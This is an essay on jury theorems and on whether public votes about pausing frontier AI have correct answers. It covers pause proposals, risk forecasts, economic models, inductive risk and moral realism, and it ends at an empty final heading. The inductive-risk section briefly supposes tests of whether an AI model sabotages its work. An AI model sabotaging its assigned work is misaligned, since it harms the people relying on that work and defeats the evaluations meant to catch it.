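# Jury theorems and whether AI risk policy questions have correct answers

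## Jury theorems and the correct answer they assume

Jury theorems are mathematical results about how a group's chance of deciding correctly depends on its size, given assumptions about its voters. The best known shows that, under certain conditions, a large crowd of barely competent people is almost sure to choose the correct option. Some political theorists use these results to defend majority rule. The same reasoning is appealing for policy on the risks of advanced AI, where the stakes are high and the experts disagree. However, a crowd can choose the correct option only if one exists. There is clearly a correct answer when a jury decides whether a defendant committed a crime, but it is much less clear that there is one when the public decides whether to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

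### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785 in an essay on majority decisions. He worried about courts condemning the innocent, and extended the argument from juries to assemblies. A law that passes without unanimity forces some people to obey a decision they think is wrong. Condorcet held that only a very high probability that the decision is true could justify this.

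In a basic jury theorem, a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of the options is correct. Each voter has the same probability, p, of voting for the correct option, and p is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so whether one voter is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the result in its modern form: as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is correct rises and tends to 1.

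Three voters who are each right with probability 0.6 are enough to show the effect. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, where the 3 is included because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is correct in both cases, so the group is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, a little better than any member alone.

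Adding two equally reliable voters can change the result only when the original three split two to one. If the three were wrong by one vote (probability 0.288), the new voters correct the decision when both are right (probability 0.36), which adds 0.104 to the group's chance of being right. If the three were right by one vote (probability 0.432), the new voters overturn the decision when both are wrong (probability 0.16), which subtracts 0.069. Five voters are therefore right with probability 0.683. At every group size, the chances that an added pair will correct a wrong decision or overturn a right one are in the ratio of p to 1 − p, so each pair helps as long as p is above one half.

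For larger groups, List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated the probability that the correct option wins:

| Number of voters | Each right with probability 0.51 | Each right with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.753 |
| 51 | 0.557 | 0.926 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.979 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | almost 1 |

A large group can make up for its members' poor judgment, but it has to be very large. A majority vote of a thousand people who are each barely better than a coin toss is about as reliable as a majority vote of eleven people who are each right six times in ten.

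The law of large numbers explains both columns. Over many independent trials, the proportion in which an event happens settles close to its probability. List and Goodin illustrate this with a fair coin. A hundred tosses might well produce 60 heads, and a thousand might produce 530. The surplus over the expected number of heads grows from 10 to 30, but it falls from 10 per cent of all tosses to 3 per cent. Likewise, if each voter is right with probability 0.51, the correct option's share of the vote settles near 51 per cent, and the majority errs only if chance pushes that share below 50 per cent. The typical chance deviation in the share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability that each voter is right and n is the number of voters. With 1,001 voters, the deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the one-point margin, and the majority errs about a quarter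 of the time. With 10,001 voters, it is half a percentage point, and the majority is right with a probability of about 0.98.

If p is below one half, the same arithmetic makes a large majority almost certain to be wrong, as Goodin and Estlund (2004) emphasise in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*. At p = 0.4, each voter chooses the incorrect option with probability 0.6, so the right-hand column of the table now gives the chance that the majority is wrong. That chance is 0.926 for 51 voters and rises as the electorate grows. Goodin and Estlund also point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, then on Condorcet's assumptions p must be close to 0.6 or close to 0.4, and you cannot tell which from the count alone. The same split could also arise outside those assumptions, if the question had no correct answer and 60 per cent of people simply liked one option more.

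### What the theorem requires of voters

Theorists call the probability p competence. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) defines the competence of a person or group as the probability that they will choose the correct answer when given a choice between a correct and an incorrect one. Condorcet's theorem connects the competence of members to the competence of the group.

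Independence requires more than a secret ballot, which only stops voters from copying each other. People who have never met may still have read the same misleading report, so that if one is mistaken, the others are more likely to be mistaken too. Theorists can restore independence by holding such shared influences fixed, but this makes the competence condition harder to satisfy.

Condorcet's argument also requires voters to be sincere, that is, to vote for the option they believe is correct. Voters who all want the truth may still vote insincerely. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a nine-member jury in which one juror believes the defendant is guilty. This juror's vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. Then four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, so guilt is less likely than it seemed, and the juror votes to acquit. If all nine reason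 this way, they unanimously acquit a defendant they all think is guilty. The reasoning is unstable because each juror assumes that the others are voting sincerely. Voters in a large electorate also have little reason to follow it, because even a slight wish to vote honestly outweighs the tiny chance of deciding the result.

Critics of jury theorems often question whether real voters meet these conditions, for example whether they are well informed or free of shared bias. These critics assume that the question being voted on has a correct answer.

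### What the theorem requires of the question

Without a correct option, competence has no meaning, because "the probability of voting correctly" refers to nothing. Independence loses its meaning too. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a decision has to be "correctness-apt", meaning factually correct or incorrect, or correct to some degree. In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, they call the existence of an objectively correct option the "main metaphysical assumption" behind such results. Condorcet made this assumption. Owen, Grofman and Feld describe him as thinking that the alternatives have an order from best to worst and that the group's task is to pick out the best, or "truest".

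The state of the world consists of the facts that determine which option is correct. In a criminal trial, the important fact is whether the defendant committed the crime. If logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, only logical facts matter. A forecast of the average global temperature in 2100 is right or wrong because of empirical facts as well. Whether a parliament should spend more on health care depends on logical and empirical facts, and also on normative facts about what is good or what people owe one another. Most political decisions likewise depend on all three kinds of fact.

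A more general version of the theory allows some answers to be more wrong than others. It gives each option a value in each possible state of the world, so convicting an innocent person can count as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. The correct option is the one with the highest value in the actual state. This loosens the requirement for a correct answer but doesn't remove it, because the values must still exist before anyone votes.

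Dietrich and Spiekermann add that the standard must not depend on how many people take part, how they deliberate, or how officials combine the votes. If an option became correct simply by winning, a majority would be right with probability 1 whether there were three voters or three million, so a theorem could not show any benefit from adding voters.

### Fair procedures and correct outcomes

Some theorists of democracy hold a purely procedural view, or one close to it, on which there is no fact about the best outcome apart from the procedure, and an outcome is right because people reached it fairly. List and Goodin contrast this with the epistemic view, on which there is such a fact and voting is a way to track it. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen, whom they quote, gave the epistemic view three elements: there is a standard of correct decisions that doesn't depend on the vote or on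 current consensus; votes express beliefs about what meets that standard, not personal preferences; and people adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

When there are only two options, epistemic democrats and proceduralists both recommend majority rule. Epistemic democrats cite Condorcet, while proceduralists can cite a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that always yields a result (even if it is a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters shift towards an option. None of these conditions refers to truth, so a society's use of majority rule doesn't show whether its members think they are discovering an answer or making one.

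On the epistemic view, a voter in a small minority after a vote has some reason to suspect that she made a mistake, provided she thinks her fellow citizens are competent. On the procedural view, she lost fairly, and there was no correct answer for her to be mistaken about. People can combine parts of both views, for example by believing that a vote on AI policy has a correct answer while caring more about everyone having an equal say than about the chance of finding it.

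Duncan Black, the Scottish economist who brought Condorcet's theorem back to attention in 1958, was among the first to doubt that it applied to politics. He dismissed the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite him and the political theorist David Miller among critics who hold that there is often no truth for voters to track. List and Goodin leave the point open, saying that the voting rules they study are good at finding the truth insofar as politics contains any truths to find.

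Black's doubt is a good objection to applying jury theorems to elections without further argument, but it does not hold for all political decisions. Whether a vaccine programme will cut deaths is a political question because governments have to act on it, yet it has a correct answer that doesn't depend on how anyone votes. The harder cases are decisions that depend only partly on such facts.

### Five complaints

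"There is no correct answer to that" can express at least five different complaints.

A question has a determinate answer if the facts and the standard for judging the options together single out one correct option. An ambiguous question has none as worded, though better wording may supply one. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that ambiguity, rather than a lack of facts, is often the real trouble in politics. A presidential election might be about who would best promote the public good, or about who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. The British referendum of 2016 asked whether the country "should" remain in the European Union, and voters could read that as a question about the national interest or as an invitation to state a preference. Estlund and colleagues observe that voters who answer different questions do not pool their wisdom. Suppose half the electorate asks which option is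 better for the country, where the correct answer is A, and half asks which is better for their region, where it is B. If each voter has a 0.6 probability of being right about their own question, A's expected share of the vote is half of 0.6 plus half of 0.4, or 50 per cent, and adding voters in the same proportions will not raise it.

A more radical objection is that no moral fact exists to settle which option is correct. Two people could agree on every consequence of a policy and still disagree about whether to adopt it. If nothing makes either of them right, the question has no correct answer, however carefully it is worded. It is a separate question whether a jury theorem needs moral realism (the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone believes or wants) or whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

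Someone can also believe firmly in moral facts and deny that they rank every pair of options. A city choosing between a concert hall and a clinic of similar cost might find that neither is better and that they are not exactly equal in value. On this view, the choice between these two has no determinate answer, though both may be clearly better than a third option, such as burning the money.

Critics of a vote may also complain that the best option is missing from the ballot. List and Goodin treat the options as given and set aside who chooses them. Their extension of the theorem to votes among several options still requires the correct option to be on the list. Someone who objects that a referendum offered two bad choices usually thinks there is a correct answer, and may be quite sure what it is. Voters can still identify the better of the two, but if "correct" means best among everything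 the government could have done, they cannot vote for the correct option.

Finally, a correct answer may exist even if nobody can know it. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, even if the evidence will always be inconclusive. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that groups of every size are fallible when the evidence can fail to settle the state of the world, because even infinitely many jurors would be interpreting the same inadequate evidence. This is a strong objection to Condorcet's conclusion that the chance of error shrinks to zero as the group grows, but it is compatible with the premise that one verdict is correct.

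It is important to separate these complaints because a reply to one usually doesn't answer another. For example, a convincing defence of moral truth does not add a missing option to the ballot, and experts' inability to agree on a forecast does not show that the forecast is neither true nor false.

A vote on pausing frontier AI raises all five problems. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a pause is a halt or limit on developing more capable ones, for a set period or until some condition is met. The question on the ballot might be "Should governments pause the development of frontier AI?" Voters would have to guess which governments, what kind of limit and for how long. They would have to weigh a disputed risk of catastrophe against benefits that a pause would delay, including some for people who are ill now. They might want a licensing scheme,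 which is not on the ballot. And if governments did pause, nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise.

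## The facts and values inside a decision to pause frontier AI

People have used "pause" to mean both a six-month break in training and a halt that could last decades. Some proposals would bind one company and others every country. A voter who supports one proposal may have good reasons to oppose another, so "should we pause frontier AI?" is several questions. Even for a specific pause, the answer depends on forecasts of its effects and on how much each outcome matters.

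### What different proposals would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted the letter in a draft bill, including the request that the pause be "public and verifiable", though the signatories did not explain how anyone would verify it. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or the use of existing products. It also put the limit there at models "larger" than GPT-4, which differs from "more powerful" because better training methods can make a small model more capable than an older, larger one.

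The same organisation released the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full wording, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and when there is "strong public buy-in". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted this with the temporary pause of 2023. The second condition is hard to fit into a jury theorem. If the public voted on whether to lift the ban, a large majority in favour would itself be a kind of public buy-in, so the vote would help to meet the condition it was supposed to check.

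The statement left open how a ban would work, so Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in the computation), and officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research, because *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that if a treaty controlled only computing power, progress would continue through better data and algorithms.

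In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass Congress. The bill defines superintelligence broadly, as a system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Scher and colleagues reserve the word for AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A model could meet the bill's definition years before it met theirs, so two people who both want to "ban superintelligence" may disagree about whether to ban a particular model. Sanders has also proposed a moratorium with Representative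 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but it would stop the construction of data centres (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

Within the industry, people more often talk about "pacing". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support the tools needed to slow automated AI development. It does not ask the government to slow development yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should slow down now but not halt training. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which in turn build even better ones.

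In November Amodei announced that, as a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how intelligent superintelligence should be allowed to become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

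| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would have to comply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories | Voluntary, with a government moratorium if laboratories did not act quickly |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | Everyone | None specified |
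| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Until it is safe to continue, potentially decades | All countries, under a coalition that the US and China would lead | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development | Permanently for the first; until a federal regulator sets rules for the second | Developers in the US | Penalties of up to 20 years in prison |
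| Anthropic's waiting period, 2026 | Using a new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | Anthropic | Voluntary |

These proposals differ so much that knowing a person supports one doesn't help much in predicting their view of another. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

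### The forecasts and the values

Even if the ballot describes one of these proposals in full, a voter still has to predict how likely a catastrophe is with the pause and without it. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see roughly a 10 per cent chance of future AI causing human extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

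Figures like these don't tell a voter what a pause would achieve. Amodei objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how governments regulate it. A voter therefore needs to know the probability of disaster both with and without a pause, and the difference depends on what people would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

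The difference also depends on rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the US and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about acting alone. They argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower progress in America would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. This is a disagreement about facts, and at most one side can be right about how quickly China would catch up after a particular pause.

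A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, many people who are ill now would die because of a ten-year pause. The number would be far smaller if AI turns out to be much less useful in medicine.

These forecasts don't establish how much the outcomes matter. Voters also have to decide how much to value people who will be born centuries from now, what level of risk is acceptable, and how to weigh the lives of people who are ill today against lives a catastrophe would end later. Scher and colleagues make a value judgment when they call a 10 per cent chance of extinction "unacceptable". They defend it by pointing out that governments already take strict precautions against far less likely and less deadly accidents, for example in the nuclear industry. This is a good argument for consistency, but someone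 could reply that society is too cautious about nuclear power, or that AI offers benefits large enough to justify more risk.

A factual disagreement about pausing frontier AI can easily look like a moral one. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Both sides therefore accept that a large enough risk would justify stopping, and much of their disagreement is about how large the risk is. They may also disagree about how much risk is too much, but you can't tell that from their different policy recommendations alone.

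### Agreeing on every forecast and disagreeing about the pause

An example separates disagreement about facts from disagreement about values. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and the loss from delaying AI's benefits would be 1 unit. Let C be how bad a catastrophe would be, in the same units. Cutting the risk by 5 percentage points prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × C, so the pause is worth it if 0.05 × C is greater than 1, which means C is greater than 20.

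Two voters could accept all of these forecasts and still disagree about the pause. Suppose one thinks a catastrophe would be 15 times as bad as the delay. For this voter, the pause prevents an expected loss of 0.75 units but the delay causes a loss of 1, so the pause is a mistake. The other sets C at 1,000, perhaps because a catastrophe would also prevent all future generations from existing. The pause then prevents an expected loss of 50 units, far more than the 1 unit lost to the delay. More research on AI could not settle their dispute unless it changed the forecasts.

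Better forecasts can still make the dispute irrelevant. Suppose the pause cuts the risk to 5 per cent if rivals comply but raises it to 12 per cent if they don't, because less careful developers take the lead. With an even chance of compliance, the overall risk under a pause is 8.5 per cent. The pause then removes only 1.5 percentage points of risk, so C must exceed about 67 to justify it, and the two voters still disagree. With only a 20 per cent chance of compliance, the risk under a pause is 10.6 per cent, which is higher than without one. Both voters should then oppose the pause, however bad they think a catastrophe would be.

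The example treats the harm of delay as a neutral unit, but how bad delay is also depends on values. Someone especially concerned about people who are ill today may think delay is much worse, which amounts to giving C a lower number.

### Published models of the same choice

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled this trade-off more realistically in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year people use it. Society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping for good, and keeps the higher standard of living if it survives.

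Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption. In one version of the model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. One more year of AI then adds 0.1, from the 10 per cent growth. The expected loss from extinction is 0.01 times the current value of life, which begins at 6 and rises by 0.1 each year as people get richer. The gain and the loss are equal when the value of life reaches 10, after 40 years. By then consumption is about 55 times higher, and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three.

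Jones then keeps the same forecasts of growth and risk but assumes that extra consumption adds less and less to wellbeing as people become rich. Society now stops after about four and a half years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. The new assumption is partly factual, because economists can estimate how much people value extra consumption by studying their behaviour. But whether society should gamble with everyone's survival as readily as individuals gamble with their own money is a further value judgment. Jones also shows that people should accept much more risk if AI makes them live longer, because AI could then save lives as well as end them.

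The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published two analyses that point in nearly opposite directions. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers the enormous number of people who could live if humanity settled other parts of the universe. Any delay means that some of these lives never happen, but because galaxies last for billions of years, even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom concluded that, on a utilitarian view that counts all possible lives equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

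By contrast, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only what happens to people who are already alive. They will all eventually die without radical medical advances, so Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people alive today even if it has up to a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. That threshold applies if people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because 40 is about 3 per cent of 1,400.

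Bostrom does not think a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and his later models include other considerations, such as extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. Accepting a high risk is still often optimal in these models. Under many of their settings, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the perspective that aims to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future. In a reply to comments on the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one.

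The 2003 and 2026 papers differ partly because they use different forecasts, but mostly because they make different choices about whose interests count. Bostrom had already observed in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive have more reason to want fast progress. A voter who reads either paper for advice on a pause would first have to decide whether possible future people count, and neither paper tries to prove that they do or don't.

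### Whether the forecasts are free of values

Some philosophers of science deny that forecasts and values can be separated as neatly as the discussion so far suggests. Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when you accept or reject a claim on incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner gave the classic version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

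The same is true of the claim that an AI model is "safe enough" to release. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be 9 times as bad as holding back a safe one. A company should then release the model only if it is more than 90 per cent confident that the model is safe. If releasing a dangerous model would be 999 times as bad, the company should be more than 99.9 per cent confident. Two experts who are both 95 per cent confident that a model is safe could therefore disagree about whether it is safe enough, even though they interpret the evidence in the same way.

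Scher and colleagues reason like this openly when they choose their limit on training. They say nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, and they suggest a low limit because they think setting it too high would have "massive" negative effects. Someone more worried about losing useful AI could accept the same evidence and suggest a higher limit.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He added that scientists often can't choose a sensible threshold for acceptance, because they don't know how people will use their results. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a vet to give to monkeys but not for a doctor to give to children.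 On this view, AI researchers should report, for example, a 95 per cent chance that a model is safe, and let voters or governments decide whether that is enough.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 per cent has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 95 per cent. Jeffrey reasonably answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. For example, a person can be fairly confident of rain without first investigating how confident they are.

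Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report, and each can also go wrong. Douglas discussed studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours is more likely to exaggerate the danger, and one who leaves them out is more likely to miss it.

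AI researchers face similar choices. Suppose they run 1,000 tests of whether a model will sabotage its work, and find 20 clear cases and 30 ambiguous ones. The rate of sabotage is 2 per cent if they count only the clear cases and 5 per cent if they count the ambiguous ones too. They should probably follow Jeffrey's advice and report both figures. But they also had to choose which tests to run, how realistic to make them, and when to stop looking for problems, and they can't report a separate probability for every choice they could have made.

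Douglas's argument shows that a voter who relies on expert forecasts may be relying partly on the experts' values without knowing it. It doesn't show that the forecasts have no correct answers. Each rat either had a tumour or didn't, whatever the pathologist was worried about. Similarly, a model either will or won't cause a catastrophe if a company releases it, however much anyone fears a mistake. But the question "Is this model safe enough?" also depends on a standard of acceptable risk, so it has a correct answer only if there is a correct standard or the ballot specifies a standard.

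### When a mixed question has a correct answer

A question that depends partly on values can still have a correct answer, though many critics would deny this. In the example of the ten-year pause, given the forecasts, the pause is right if C is greater than 20. If moral facts fix C at 200, the pause is correct by 9 units, and the voter who puts C at 15 is mistaken, just like someone who gets the forecasts wrong. If there are no such facts, and nothing weaker can replace them, the forecasts determine only which option is best for each value of C.

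The values don't need to be exact. Suppose C has no precise true value, but any value below 50 would be a moral error. Every permissible value is then above 20, so the pause is still correct. This imprecision matters only if the permissible range includes numbers on both sides of 20, as a range from 10 to 1,000 does.

An ambiguous question about whether to pause can cause trouble even if the values are exact and everyone knows them. Suppose all voters correctly put C at 200 and agree on every forecast. They agree that a ten-year global treaty would cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, for a net gain of 9 units. They also agree that if the United States paused alone for six months, rivals would catch up and the risk would stay the same. The American pause would last a twentieth as long as the treaty, so assume that it would cost a twentieth as much, or 0.05 units. The correct answer is yes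 to the treaty and no to the American pause.

The question on the ballot is only "Should we pause frontier AI?" Sixty per cent of voters assume it means the treaty and vote yes, and 40 per cent assume it means the American pause and vote no. Every voter has correctly answered the question they had in mind, so the 60–40 result shows only how people read the ballot. If the government responds by pausing for six months on its own, it will have used a clear majority to justify a policy that every voter thinks is wrong. A more precise ballot would have prevented this without settling any dispute about morality or the future of AI.

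## Moral truth and what might stand in for it

In the example of the ten-year pause, pausing is right if a catastrophe would be more than 20 times as bad as the delay. Whether it would be is a moral question. If that question has no correct answer, a jury theorem can't apply to the vote, even if everyone agrees on the forecasts. Moral realists believe in moral facts that could settle it. A jury theorem requires only something weaker, a standard of correctness that is independent of the vote. That standard could depend on what people in a society already believe, or on what they would agree to under better conditions.

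### Doubts about political truth

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg wrote in 2015 that democracy mostly deals with questions that are not "plausibly truth-apt", meaning that their answers cannot be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar objection by Russell Muirhead to Hélène Landemore, who argues that large and diverse groups make better decisions. It also refers to Gerald Gaus, who examined which political claims the philosopher David Estlund can treat as true or false.

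The most thorough version of this doubt is noncognitivism, the view that moral judgments express emotions or recommend actions, and so are neither true nor false. On this view, "we ought to pause frontier AI" is closer to "let's pause" than to a description. Two voters who share every forecast and still disagree would then just want different things, and a vote would only count how many people want each.

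In *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund suggests that such doubts often have political motives. The economist Kenneth Arrow, for example, rejected the idea of an objective social good partly because it could justify government by an elite. If there is a truth about what society should do, some people probably know it better than others, and they might claim a right to rule. By contrast, Duncan Black, who revived Condorcet's theorem, seems to have thought that a claim is meaningless unless experience could in principle verify it.

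In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) accepts that some people know better but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the would-be ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A democrat can therefore reject rule by experts without denying that there are political truths.

The book also offers a "very minimal" notion of moral truth. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong for a company to hide a dangerous flaw in its AI model accepts a moral truth in this sense. Few people believe that nothing is right or wrong, so this is a good answer to someone who denies all political truth.

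This answer is much weaker against someone who doubts only that there is a truth about the pause. That person could agree that wiping out humanity would be terrible and still deny that there is any fact about whether it would be 15 or 200 times as bad as a ten-year delay.

The minimal notion of truth also doesn't help much in applying a jury theorem. A 60–40 vote for a pause can't by itself show whether the voters are competent, and the word "true" doesn't change that. Supporters and opponents of the pause will each say their own view is true, and both will be using the word properly. To persuade both sides, an argument from the theorem would need a standard they could accept while still disagreeing about the answer.

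### What could make a pause correct

Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann suggest three possible standards in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018) and think that any of them would make jury theorems relevant to politics.

If moral realism is true, a pause is correct if preventing a catastrophe really matters enough to justify the delay, and voters have to judge how much it matters. A whole country could be wrong to believe that a catastrophe would be only 15 times as bad as the delay.

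Moral conventionalists think that communities create moral values, so the correct decision is the one that fits the norms in force "around here". A voter's job is then a little like a judge's, because she has to work out what her society's principles imply, whatever she thinks of them. For example, if her society has long refused to let businesses endanger the public without consent, that counts in favour of a pause.

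However, people have had little time to develop norms about risking everyone's lives for a new technology, and their older norms conflict. Nuclear regulators insist on a very low chance of a serious accident, but doctors may offer dying patients a treatment that could kill them. If a community is divided over which norm suits AI better, conventionalism may give no answer.

Moral majoritarianism is meant for communities whose members have different values. Under it, the correct decision is the one that is correct from the larger group's point of view, within limits that protect minorities. Suppose 60 per cent of citizens think a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as the delay, and 40 per cent think it would be 15 times as bad. On the forecasts in the example, a pause is correct from the majority's point of view and therefore correct for the country.

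The winning option can still be incorrect. If enough of the cautious 60 per cent wrongly believe that the pause would not reduce the risk, the pause will lose, and the country will have made a mistake by the majority's own values. Voters therefore have something to get right, and a jury theorem could in principle apply.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue more generally in the Stanford Encyclopedia that jury theorems can apply to moral facts that people create, as long as they create them before the decision. Constructivists believe that moral facts are of this kind, created for instance when people come to share certain norms. A norm that a society settled on 50 years ago can serve as a standard for today's vote, even if it has no deeper foundation.

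AI policy questions might not meet the condition about timing. If citizens form their norms about superintelligence during a referendum campaign, the standard depends on the same debate that is supposed to help them find the correct answer. A longer campaign might then change which answer is correct as well as how likely voters are to choose it. This could easily happen, because people are still working out what they think about superintelligence.

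Theorists can avoid the problem by appealing to an agreement that nobody has made. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that voters should try to discover the "general will", or what all citizens' wills have in common. He held that a citizen who lost a properly conducted vote should conclude that she had been mistaken about the general will. Joshua Cohen built an account of voting on this idea, and later wrote that outcomes are democratically legitimate if equals would agree to them after free and reasoned discussion. Estlund points out in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that this standard is independent, because the ideal discussion differs from any that citizens really have.

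For Rousseau, a pause would be correct if it served a will that all citizens share, perhaps the will to survive. For Cohen, it would be correct if free and equal people would agree to it, so voters would have to predict how an imaginary discussion would end. The participants would presumably agree that extinction is worth avoiding, but they might not agree on how long sick people should wait for new treatments in order to reduce that risk. If they would still disagree after considering every argument, Cohen's standard doesn't give an answer either.

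Some philosophers who defend standards like these avoid the word "true". John Rawls preferred to use "reasonable" for the principles that people would choose under fair conditions, and Jürgen Habermas thought that the validity of moral claims is only analogous to truth. Estlund replies in *Making truth safe for democracy* that if an action can fall short of a standard, and people can be wrong about which standard is appropriate, then claims about these matters can already be true or false. A jury theorem can call the best option "true" or "reasonable", provided that voters can be wrong about which option is best.

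### Schamberger's dilemma

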